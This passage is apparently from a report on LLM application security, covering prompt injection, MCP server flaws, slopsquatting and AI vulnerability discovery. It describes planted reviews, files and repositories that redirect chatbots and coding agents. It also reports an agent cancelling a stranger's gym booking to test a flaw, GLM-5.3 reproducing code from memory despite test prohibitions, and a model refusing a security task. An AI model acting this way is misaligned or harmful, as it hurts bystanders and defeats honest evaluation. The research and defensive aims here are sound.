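The program takes the customer's identity from the login, not from the model's answer. The chatbot that gave out strangers' addresses did not do this. The design is less flexible, because a customer who asks how much she spent on kitchen equipment last winter gets no answer until a programmer adds a query for it. A program that must allow free-form questions can instead run the model's query on a view of the database that contains only that customer's rows.

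Approval works only if the refund screen shows the employee the amount and recipient from the request itself, not the model's description of it. Otherwise the instructions in the review can also change the description, much as one of the job advertisements made the chatbot hide its change to a victim's email address.

### Coding agents and the servers they use

Coding agents are harder to restrict because they work mostly by running commands and changing files. Many also use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a database search or a calendar, and the agent's model chooses which one to call and with what input.

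One such server, aws-mcp-server, ran commands for Amazon's cloud service. It did not properly check the command text, so a caller could add any second command (CVE-2025-5277). A server like this often runs only on a programmer's own computer, where an outside attacker can't contact it directly. The security company Snyk showed how an attacker could still reach it through the programmer's coding assistant. The attacker puts instructions in a file in a code project. The programmer refers the assistant to that file and later asks for something harmless, such as a list of stored data. The model adds the attacker's command to its request, and the server runs both. The flaw is ordinary command injection and should be fixed in the server.

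Attackers can exploit some servers without going through a model. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tests of MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. The researchers confirmed 640 servers in real use, examined 414 of them by sending requests, and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection and server-side request forgery. Of the 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a common standard for controlling access, although some may have had another form of login. Across all the confirmed servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that let a caller run shell commands without access controls. Within three days, between one round of testing and the next, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared.

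A server that was safe when a programmer installed it can also change later. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined a public registry of MCP servers and scanned the code of 14,353 of them. Half of the servers with several published versions had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 370 cases, the address moved to a different host while the name stayed the same. Most of these moves may be innocent, but an attacker who takes over a server could make the same change, and users would still see the name they had approved. Servers with unannounced changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding, but this doesn't show that the changes caused the flaws, since large and active projects may have more of both.

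### How common these flaws are

Vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through a model make up a small part of the public record. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components on the target list of Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Five researchers traced how an attack on each vulnerability would work. Only 41 of the attacks, or 1.4%, had to go through a model. Another 75 vulnerabilities were in software that uses language models but could be exploited without going through one. The team judged the remaining 2,772 unrelated to language models.

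The 41 break down by what the program did with the model's output:

| What the program did | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Ran generated code or expressions | 20 |
| Ran generated database queries | 7 |
| Let the model choose a tool or its input | 7 |
| Displayed the output unsafely | 4 |
| Parsed or forwarded the output unsafely | 3 |

Of these, 21 were critical, a larger share than in any comparison group, probably in part because so many allow an attacker to run code. These vulnerabilities also appear harder to repair. When Ma and colleagues had coding agents fix them, the success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for ordinary vulnerabilities. A repair must block the attack without removing the feature, but about 72% of the agents' patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests.

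Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found higher shares in a narrower set. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mention terms related to language models. They labelled 100 from relevant packages by hand, using a published list of risks in LLM applications. Prompt injection applied to 18% and excessive permissions for the model to 20%, though one advisory could have several labels. The difference from Ma and colleagues' figures is smaller than it looks, because 35% of the vulnerabilities in their set needed a model once the 2,772 unrelated ones are left out. Shifat and colleagues also found no new type of coding mistake. The most frequent types were code injection, unsafe loading of data and command injection.

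Both studies rely on public records. Advisories have no field for whether a model is involved, so researchers have to read each one. The studies barely cover assistants that companies build for their own use, because flaws in those seldom receive an identifier. LLMSmith's result for 51 apps suggests that such flaws can be common where a program runs generated code, but the apps date from 2023.

### Filtering the text or limiting the program

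A developer can try to stop hostile text from influencing the model, or assume that it sometimes will and limit what the model's output can do. Pedro and colleagues tested both approaches on an existing bookshop application to which they had added a chatbot. They repeated the seven attacks from their job site, which all worked on the unprotected bookshop, and then tried four defences.

Two defences limited the program. One was a read-only account, and the other rewrote every query so that it could see only the current user's rows. A third loaded the user's data into the prompt beforehand, so that the chatbot did not have to query the user table. The fourth was a filter, a second model that checked query results for hidden instructions before the first model saw them. These are the attacks that each one stopped:

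| Attack | Read-only account | Rewritten queries | Data loaded beforehand | Second model as filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Yes | | | |
| Change a user's record | Yes | | | |
| List all users' data | | Yes | Yes | |
| Delete a table despite a rule in the prompt | Yes | | | |
| Read another user's data despite a rule | | Yes | Yes | |
| Give a false answer because of planted text | | | | Yes |
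| Change a victim's email because of planted text | Yes | | | Yes |

The read-only account and the rewritten queries together stopped every attack except the false answer, because in that attack the chatbot only read data that it was allowed to read. The filter caught the false answer, but Pedro and colleagues call the filter a partial defence, since an attacker can also aim a prompt injection at the filter's own model. The filter was also the slowest defence, adding about 0.4 seconds per answer, compared with about 2 milliseconds for rewriting a query.

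The researchers designed these defences for attacks they already knew and used only GPT-3.5, so the filter's result is weak evidence about other attacks or models. The read-only account is less affected, because the database blocks any command to delete a table, whichever model wrote it. Query rewriting also does not depend on the model, but a mistake in the rewriting code could let a query through.

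Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested rules in the prompt on more recent models. They gave the ticket site's assistant a list of permitted addresses and told it to refuse all others. With these rules, no direct attack succeeded on any of the seven models. They then planted a review claiming that an administration page was now on the list. Llama 3.3 fetched the page in all ten attempts, and the other six models refused every time. Without the rules, a planted review had worked on Llama 3.3 in six attempts and on OpenAI's open model GPT-oss in five.

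The rules therefore seemed to protect GPT-oss and make Llama 3.3 worse. But the researchers had changed the review to suit the rules, so Llama 3.3 may have done worse because the attack was better. They also ran all ten attempts in one conversation, where earlier answers can influence later ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave shorter refusals as the attempts went on. The researchers did not try to optimise their attacks against the models that refused. They recommend having the program build each address from a checked event number, so that the model never supplies an address, but they did not test this.

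Filters on generated code have a similar weakness to filters on prompts. PandasAI's sandbox restricted certain keywords and functions, and Liu, Deng and colleagues got around it with other features of Python. They also bypassed a fix in LlamaIndex, another framework, with an outside library. Two of the apps they attacked ran the generated code in the visitor's own browser instead of on the server, so an attacker could run code only on the attacker's own computer. But the browser must first download a Python interpreter, and only some libraries work in it.

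Limits on the program are hardest to apply when an assistant needs private data and also reads text from outsiders. EchoLeak depended on both, and on a way to send data out. Removing the email search would have made Copilot much less useful, but a developer can often restrict the outgoing path without recognising an attack. Amazon did this by stopping Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, from displaying links after researchers found a similar leak.

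## What happens when a model recommends a package that does not exist?

Usually the installation fails, and the programmer looks for another package. But if an attacker has published something under the invented name, the same command installs the attacker's code. In a large test of models from 2023 and 2024, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those that open models recommended did not exist. For leading models from 2026, the rate is still about 4% to 5%. Models repeat many invented names every time someone asks the same question, so an attacker can collect them in advance. Attackers have published malware under a few names that models also suggest, but it is rarely clear whether a model's mistake led anyone to install it.

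### How an attacker uses an invented name

Most programs include packages, pieces of software that other people have published for reuse. Python programmers get them mainly from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. The command `pip install` followed by a name downloads whatever package has that name on PyPI, along with any packages it depends on. A package can run code while it installs, so a malicious one can copy passwords before anyone uses it. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first uploads.

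Suppose the web shop's programmer asks an assistant for a function that exports orders as a PDF. The model writes the function and adds a command that installs a package with a fitting name. Unless the model uses a search tool, it has not looked the name up. It predicts likely text, and a name made of familiar parts can be likely even if no such package exists. Researchers call recommending a nonexistent package "package hallucination".

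An attacker can ask the same model many similar questions, find which of the recommended packages are missing from the registry, and publish malware under those names. A programmer who later gets one of those names from the model and follows the advice installs the malware, although the attacker never contacted the programmer or tampered with the model. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, a Czech article, credits the term slopsquatting to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who introduced it in April 2025. The term combines "slop", a word for careless AI output, with typosquatting, the older practice of registering misspellings of popular packages.

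In another older attack, dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package under the name of a company's internal one and hopes that the company's tools download the public version. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) notes that finding the internal names was the slow part of this attack. Alex Birsan, the researcher who made it widely known, had to search leaked files and error messages for each company. In slopsquatting, the attacker can take candidate names from the model's output.

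### How often models invented names in 2024

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues ran the largest early test, on three OpenAI models and 13 open ones. Their paper, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models answered the Python prompts and 14 answered the JavaScript prompts, which produced 576,000 code samples.

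A package and the module that a program imports from it can have different names, so code alone does not always show which package it needs. The researchers therefore collected names from install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the task needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

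The models recommended packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of these recommendations (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist. The recommendations included 205,474 distinct made-up names. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the lowest rate among open models was 13.63%. Most of the recommendations came from 13 open models that the researchers ran in compressed form, so the overall figure is a poor guide to a current commercial assistant. Headlines often present it as the rate for AI in general, as does Churchill (2026) in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*.

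An attacker has to publish a package before the victim tries to install it, so a name that a model produces only once is of little use. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts, more than once for 58%, and never for 39%. A few repetitions are therefore enough to separate the stable names from the random slips. But the researchers repeated the prompts word for word, so the test does not show how often two programmers who phrase the same request differently would get the same name.

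Making a model's word choice less random does not eliminate the invented package names that keep recurring. When Spracklen and colleagues tried several settings that exclude improbable words, the rate of invented names rose slightly. For many prompts, the invented name is probably the model's most likely answer.

### Has the rate fallen?

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries. These are the shares of package mentions that were invented, in percent:

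| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

Commercial models now invent package names about as often as OpenAI's models did in 2024. Open models have improved most clearly, since DeepSeek V3.2 now does as well as its commercial rivals. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented package name.

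The comparison with 2024 is rough. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking the models, whereas Churilov took his from install commands and import lines. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look lower. Small changes in method also matter. Churilov's first published rates were about a quarter higher than his later ones, mainly because he had counted the import names of real packages as invented packages.

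Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek with under two billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. The rate would have been 32.3% if it had included modules that come with Python and need no installation.

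Invented package names are most useful to an attacker when several models share them. In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model each. Churilov found that all five of his models invented 104 of the same names, out of 2,282. An attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of all four companies' models. He suggests that the models learned the wrong names from the same tutorials and forum posts. If so, no single developer can remove the problem for everyone.

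### Agents that can look names up

A coding agent can search the web or query a registry before it installs anything. It also notices when an installation fails and can then look for another package. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation no longer fails, so the agent doesn't get this warning.

*Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report by Park for the security company Trend Micro, compared eleven models with agents on web programming tasks that called for the newest libraries. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex invented roughly half as many package names as the models alone. The Cursor editor, with tools for live searches and up-to-date documentation, invented names only occasionally, in some cases because it had found a real JavaScript package and recommended it for Python. Park ran the agents by hand on only the ten tasks where the models had done worst, so the results are better evidence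 that agents invent fewer names than of how often they invent them.

A model with a search tool does not always use it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, studied a related problem, in which a user asks an agent to download a GitHub project by name and the agent has to supply the owner's name. Cursor's command-line agent skipped the search in 32% of 1,381 runs. It gave the right address in 93.4% of the runs with a search and in 0.9% of those without.

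Most of the projects in that test dated from 2025, too recent for the models to know them well. The models alone were wrong only 0.9% of the time on five famous projects from before 2019, so without a search they would fail far less often on well-known software. Whether an agent searched also depended on how the request was worded. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never searched when told to "clone" a project but searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for cloning it, while Gemini 3 Flash did nearly the opposite.

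Spira and colleagues then registered one of the invented addresses and put test instructions there. Six coding assistants downloaded the planted project in 7 to 20 of 20 attempts and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of all attempts.

Agents seldom add a new package in ordinary work. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests from agents did so. Nearly all the prompts in the laboratory tests invite a package recommendation, so the rates from those tests overstate the share of ordinary tasks in which an agent would invent a package name.

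### Names that people have registered

Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security gave the best-known demonstration. Models kept recommending `huggingface-cli` in place of the real package `huggingface_hub`, so he published an empty package under the wrong name. Root.cz reports that it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months and that Alibaba had copied the faulty install command into the documentation of one of its projects. Download counts include downloads by automated tools, so the number of people who followed a model's advice is unknown.

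In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found the npm name `react-codeshift`, which combines the names of two real tools, in a set of instructions for coding agents. A model had probably written the instructions, and other programmers had copied them into 237 projects. Nobody had published the package, so Eriksen registered it. It received a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

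Agents will also try to install unregistered packages that people, rather than models, have named. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers found such names in documentation companies publish for AI agents. They registered one, and within an hour a large company's agent had contacted their server.

There is less evidence of real attacks. According to Root.cz, Koi Security described PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious npm packages, in October 2025 and linked its package names to slopsquatting. The names suggest what the attackers intended, but not how each victim came to install a package. It is also unclear whether models led people to install the malicious package `unused-imports`. *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026), from the security vendor Xygeni, calls it a name that models invent in place of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`,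 while DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* describes it as a trap for developers who confuse the two, which people can do without a model. Xygeni reports that the name still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had blocked the package.

Churilov measured how often anyone registers the package names that models invent. Of his 2,282 names, 25 had been registered about six months later, one of them with malware that npm then removed. He did not inspect the contents of 22 of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. His list of the 104 shared names had been public by accident for most of that time. Only one of them was registered, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication on registration. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the test. Thirteen of these were on npm, which now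 holds them itself.

### Defences

Checking that a recommended package exists does not help once an attacker has registered the name. It also fails to catch real packages that do something else. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. That package exists, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The right one is `tabula-py`, which programs import as `tabula`. Schipper also looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and found all four on PyPI.

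Some defences change the model or restrict its output, and most of them also rely on a list of packages. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on their own valid answers. This cut DeepSeek's rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Giving the models suggestions from a database of popular packages only cut DeepSeek's rate to 12.2%. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) reduced invented names by 88% without lowering coding scores. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks each name while the model is writing it. If the list comes straight from the registry, an attacker's package counts as valid, and training on that list can teach the model to recommend it.

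npm rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones, but in the 2024 test only 13.4% of invented names were within two characters of a real package's name. PyPI also blocks certain names, but its security team told Churilov that outsiders could still register 41 of the names on his original list.

A package's age, publisher and download count are better evidence of whether it is safe than the fact that it exists. Churchill reports second-hand that an engineer at the software company Softjourn was about to install a package that an agent had recommended. A manual check, which company rules required, showed that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The package was malware. But an attacker can wait until a package passes such checks. After three months, `huggingface-cli` would have passed most thresholds for age and popularity.

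A waiting period also conflicts with the common advice to use the newest version. Agents often pick outdated versions, which may have known vulnerabilities. *YUL* (2026) corrects this by querying the registry for every package, and agents using it got the latest release in 91 of 96 runs that had started with an old one. But people have had the least time to examine the latest release. A team can resolve the conflict by choosing the newest release that is older than, say, two weeks, with exceptions for urgent security fixes.

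An allow list limits installation to packages that someone has approved. It blocks an unknown package, however old or popular, as long as the person approving packages does more than confirm that the name exists. Spracklen and colleagues consider such lists more effective than an existence check, but blunt and laborious to maintain. An approved package can also become malicious later if an attacker takes over its publisher's account.

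Lock files help with that last problem by recording the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum of its contents, so that later installations get the same files. They don't protect against a malicious package when it is first added. If the web shop's programmer installs an attacker's package and saves the lock file, every colleague who installs from it gets the same malware.

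Agent skills, the kind of instructions in which Eriksen found `react-codeshift`, usually lack this protection. According to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), skill authors publish them without lock files or the automated checks that established package registries use, and their commands run with the user's permissions. An agent that follows such a skill may look up the package name again on each new computer, so an attacker who registers the name later can still reach users who installed the skill long before.

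## How do language models find unknown flaws in existing software?

A model reads a program's source code and suggests where it might contain flaws. Other software then runs the program to test each suggestion, because models also describe flaws that don't exist and real flaws are rare in most code. Memory errors are the easiest to confirm because a checking tool can stop the program when one occurs, whereas a program with a missing permission check appears to work normally. On CyberGym, a benchmark of old flaws, the best reported score rose from 11.9% in mid-2025 to 84.5% in August 2026, but the tasks include a description of the flaw. Models that anyone can download are about four months behind the leading closed ones.

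### From a target to a patch

Suppose the web shop shrinks product photos with a library written in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. The photos come from suppliers, so a mistake in the library could let an outsider's file damage the shop's server. That makes the library a sensible place to look for flaws, and a person usually chooses where to look. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), by the security start-up AISLE, describes the company's own system, which scans code, sorts its findings, writes patches and checks them, while humans choose the targets and oversee the work.

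The agent starts with the functions that read photo files and with the git history, which shows where people have fixed mistakes before. One function copies a photo's caption into a space for 64 characters without checking the caption's length. A longer caption might overwrite whatever the program keeps next to that space, so the agent makes a photo with one and opens it with a copy of the library that includes a memory checker. AddressSanitizer, a common checker, stops a program when it touches memory that it hasn't reserved and reports the line responsible. If nothing happens, the agent may find that an earlier function already shortens every caption, in which case it drops the idea.

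A crash alone does not prove a vulnerability, so the agent repeats the test on a clean copy of the current release. The photo has to enter the program the way a supplier's photo would, because an agent that calls an internal function directly can crash it with values that the real program never passes.

The system then removes duplicates. A hundred damaged photos may crash the library in many places because of one missing comparison, so the system groups the crashes by location and checks whether a single fix stops them all. It also searches the project's public bug reports, but it has no access to private ones. For example, AISLE reported the OpenSSL flaw CVE-2025-11187, and another researcher reported it independently 33 days later.

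The severity depends on who can supply the photo and what the overwritten memory controls. A model can draft a CVSS score from the code, but the score may not reflect that most shops accept photos only from logged-in staff. Finally, the agent writes a patch, in this case a single comparison, and reruns the proof of concept and the project's tests. According to AISLE, the official release included a patch proposed by its system in five of the twelve OpenSSL cases, after people at both AISLE and OpenSSL had reviewed it.

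Finding a flaw and confirming it against widely used software can take only a few days. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a timeline from the security company Wiz. Its researchers used their own system and two language models to find a flaw in the PHP language on 19 August 2026. They confirmed it against the website software Drupal the next day and against WordPress the day after.

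### Static analysis and fuzzing

Security researchers had automated the search for flaws long before language models. Static analysis tools cover a whole project quickly and give the same answer every time. But they often can't tell whether an attacker could exploit a pattern they flag, and they miss many real flaws, as the tests by Yu and colleagues showed.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and recording which ones crash it. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so there is little doubt that something went wrong. But someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the right function. Fuzzers also often fail to reach code that runs only under conditions random data almost never meets, and an ordinary fuzzer detects only crashes and hangs.

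A language model can use information that those tools ignore, such as comments, function names and documentation. Anthropic's February 2026 account of flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example from CGIF, a library that writes GIF images. Its programmers had assumed that compressed data is never larger than the original, but GIF's compression method makes some images larger, and these overflow the space the library reserved for them. A fuzzer could run every line of that code without producing such an image. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw by working out how the compression method behaves.

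Models are slower and more expensive per line than scanners, and they can miss a flaw in one run and report it in the next. Most systems therefore combine the methods. A scanner can list every place where the shop builds a query, a model can judge which of those places receive text from outside, and a fuzzer or a test script can test the ones that remain. Models also write fuzzing harnesses. Google reported in November 2024 that model-written harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects, had led to the discovery of 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL.

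### Proving that a flaw is real

The agent needs an oracle to decide whether the program has misbehaved. For a memory error, the checker provides one without knowing anything about the program's purpose. Other flaws require more knowledge:

| Flaw | What a tester sees | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside reserved memory | The checker stops the program | Nothing further |
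| Encryption that leaves some data readable | The program runs normally | What the encryption standard requires |
| A timing leak | Small differences in running time | Which values are secret |
| A missing permission check | An ordinary, successful answer | Who may do what |

Some of the flaws AISLE found in OpenSSL don't cause a crash, so a search for crashes alone would miss them. In CVE-2025-9231, the library computed correct digital signatures, but on some processors the time it took varied in a way that could in principle reveal the private key. Another flaw left the last few bytes of a message unencrypted in one mode of operation.

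Missing permission checks are even harder to find. A forbidden action succeeds just as an allowed one does, as with the patient records in OpenEMR, so the agent has to know which actions are forbidden. It can infer from common sense that the web shop's customers may not see each other's orders, but not which employees may issue refunds above a certain amount. If the project documents who may do what, the agent can create two test accounts and try each forbidden action.

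Models sometimes work out for themselves what rule the software should enforce. Willison quotes an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that was using an Australian gym's booking website for its user. The agent noticed that the site didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. To confirm this, it cancelled the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third. The agent was right, but it had tested the flaw on a stranger's booking instead of a test account.

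Maintainers make the final judgement on reports. AISLE therefore tested its system on live projects, arguing that maintainers with little time and strict criteria have no motive to accept weak reports. Their acceptance shows that those reports were good, but not how many candidates the system produced and discarded.

### Why most reports can be false

Suppose an agent examines 1,000 places in a program, 10 of which contain a flaw. If it reports 90% of the flaws and wrongly reports 5% of the 990 sound places, it makes 9 correct reports and about 50 false ones. The agent has classified 95% of the places correctly, but only 15% of its reports are right.

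In general, if b is the share of places with a flaw, d the share of flaws that the agent detects, and f the share of sound places it reports by mistake, the share of correct reports is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). Changing one number at a time shows which matter most:

| Case | Real flaws reported | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| The agent detects every flaw | 10 | 50 | 17% |
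| It wrongly reports only 1% of sound places | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Only 1 of the 1,000 places has a flaw | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| A test discards 98% of the false reports and one real one | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Better detection hardly raises the share of reports that are true. Fewer false alarms raise it a great deal, and a confirming test raises it most, even if the test misses a real flaw. The fourth row also shows why carefully maintained projects are difficult targets. As maintainers fix flaws, the share of true reports falls unless the agent's false alarm rate falls too.

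In 2025, Semgrep, a company that sells a static analysis tool, had coding agents look for vulnerabilities in 11 open-source Python web applications by reading the code. Claude Code, with the model Claude Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, but only 14% of its reports were right. OpenAI's Codex found 21, and 18% of its reports were right. Claude Code was most accurate on missing checks of who owns a record (22% of reports right) and least accurate on SQL injection (5%). This may be because reading the code is enough to notice a missing check, while finding SQL injection often requires following a value through several files.

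Security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model about 3,300 lines of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code, which contained a flaw he already knew about. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times and reported nonexistent flaws 28 times. When he gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw only once. But in those runs o3 also reported a real flaw that nobody had known about, now CVE-2025-37899.

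Newer systems seem to produce better reports, although the evidence is less systematic. AISLE says it privately sent more than 30 further issues to the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, and that most were real security problems. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, estimated in August 2026 that about 75% of the security reports he receives contain something that needs attention. That figure covers all reports to one project, whether written by people or models, and includes reports that are only partly right.

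### Relatives of known bugs

An agent can improve its odds of finding a flaw by starting from a known one. If the programmers of a photo library forgot to check the length of a caption, they may also have forgotten to check the length of the author's name. Searching for similar mistakes is called variant analysis, and a good place to start is the project's record of past fixes.

Google's Big Sleep agent found its first publicly reported flaw in 2024, in the widely used database program SQLite. Researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for similar problems that remained. It found a memory error caused by SQLite mishandling a special value. The developers fixed the error the day they received the report, before the faulty code had appeared in an official release. SQLite's existing tests had not caught the error, and neither did 150 processor-hours of fuzzing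 that the researchers ran afterwards.

Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar without being told to. According to Anthropic, it first tried fuzzing Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, and reading its code, but found nothing. It then searched the git history, noticed a change that added a missing bounds check, and found another call to the same function without the check.

Attackers can also find a flaw by reading the patch that repairs it, since the patch shows which lines were wrong. Anthropic calls a flaw an N-day if it is already public but only some users have fixed it. Searching an entire program means looking for perhaps 10 flaws in 1,000 places, but a security patch narrows the search to a few places, at least one of which almost certainly had a flaw. This removes most of the false alarms that make ordinary searching expensive.

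In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, described how soon a flaw can be targeted after its patch becomes public. He considered it reasonable to release a fix within a week or two, but about ten minutes after the patch was made public for discussion, his website was receiving requests that tested for the flaw. He concluded that automated programs were watching public code repositories. The requests don't prove that a language model read the patch, but Madhavapeddy showed with his own agents that a small hint is enough to find such a flaw. When Claude Fable refused the task, he used DeepSeek V4 Pro instead.

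### From Naptime to Mythos Preview

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, which Google's security research team Project Zero described in June 2024. Naptime gave a model a code browser, a debugger, a place to run Python scripts, and a way to submit an answer that a program could check. Meta had recently published a set of short artificial programs with memory errors. On its buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 in Meta's own evaluation and 1.00 in Naptime. On harder memory errors, its score rose from 0.24 to 0.76.

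The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested complete systems on real software. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Without human help, their programs had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source C and Java projects. Teams lost points for wrong submissions. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. Most teams, including the winner, Team Atlanta, combined language models with fuzzing, while Theori, in third place, relied mainly on models.

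By February 2026, a general-purpose model could do much of this with ordinary tools. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 debuggers, fuzzers and current versions of open-source projects, but no instructions on how to search. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors because they are easy to confirm, and reported more than 500 high-severity flaws.

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. In the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Opus 4.6 was already finding flaws in large numbers, so Mythos Preview's biggest advance over it may have been in turning flaws into working attacks.

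Other models have also improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports on a test of 50 models by the security company Forescout. Every model completed the basic vulnerability research tasks, so those tasks no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Half of the models could also write a working exploit without help. A year earlier, 55% of the models Forescout tested had failed basic vulnerability research.

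### What CyberGym measures

CyberGym, which researchers at UC Berkeley introduced in June 2025, is the most widely quoted benchmark in this area. It has 1,507 tasks, each based on a real flaw from one of 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The best combination of agent and model in the original test succeeded on 11.9% of the tasks.

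The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, reported much higher scores when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. Baptista and Chen noted in a news report on the launch that nobody had independently verified the results. Even if the scores are accurate, GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 by about ten tasks, which could be chance.

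The description gives the agent the hypothesis, so the agent only has to build the input. This makes the benchmark a test of reproducing known flaws more than of discovering new ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes this point and also cites the CyberGym paper's finding that the agents' inputs caused 759 crashes that might have come from unknown flaws. The researchers examined these crashes by hand and found only 9 unknown flaws. Many of the other crashes were probably repeats or came from known flaws.

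Models may also find flaws by recalling the code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some runs the recalled code gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

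A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by comparing the code with what it remembers, but this doesn't work for a flaw that has been there since the beginning. Irregular had also seen closed models use memory this way. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, and GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory in separate tests that prohibited it.

### The model or the software around it

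The software around a model can greatly affect its results. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo went from failing almost every buffer overflow test to passing them all. CyberGym compared four agent programs that used the same model, GPT-4.1. Their success rates were similar, but they solved different tasks, and together they solved almost twice as many as the best one alone. Running several agents on the same code may therefore find more flaws than running one agent repeatedly.

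In April 2026, AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples of what Mythos Preview could do, cut out the relevant code, and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE, which sells a system for finding flaws with models, concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. But choosing the right function out of a whole operating system is a large part of the work, and AISLE had already done it. Several of the small models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the code. False alarms like these make a search of 1,000 places wasteful.

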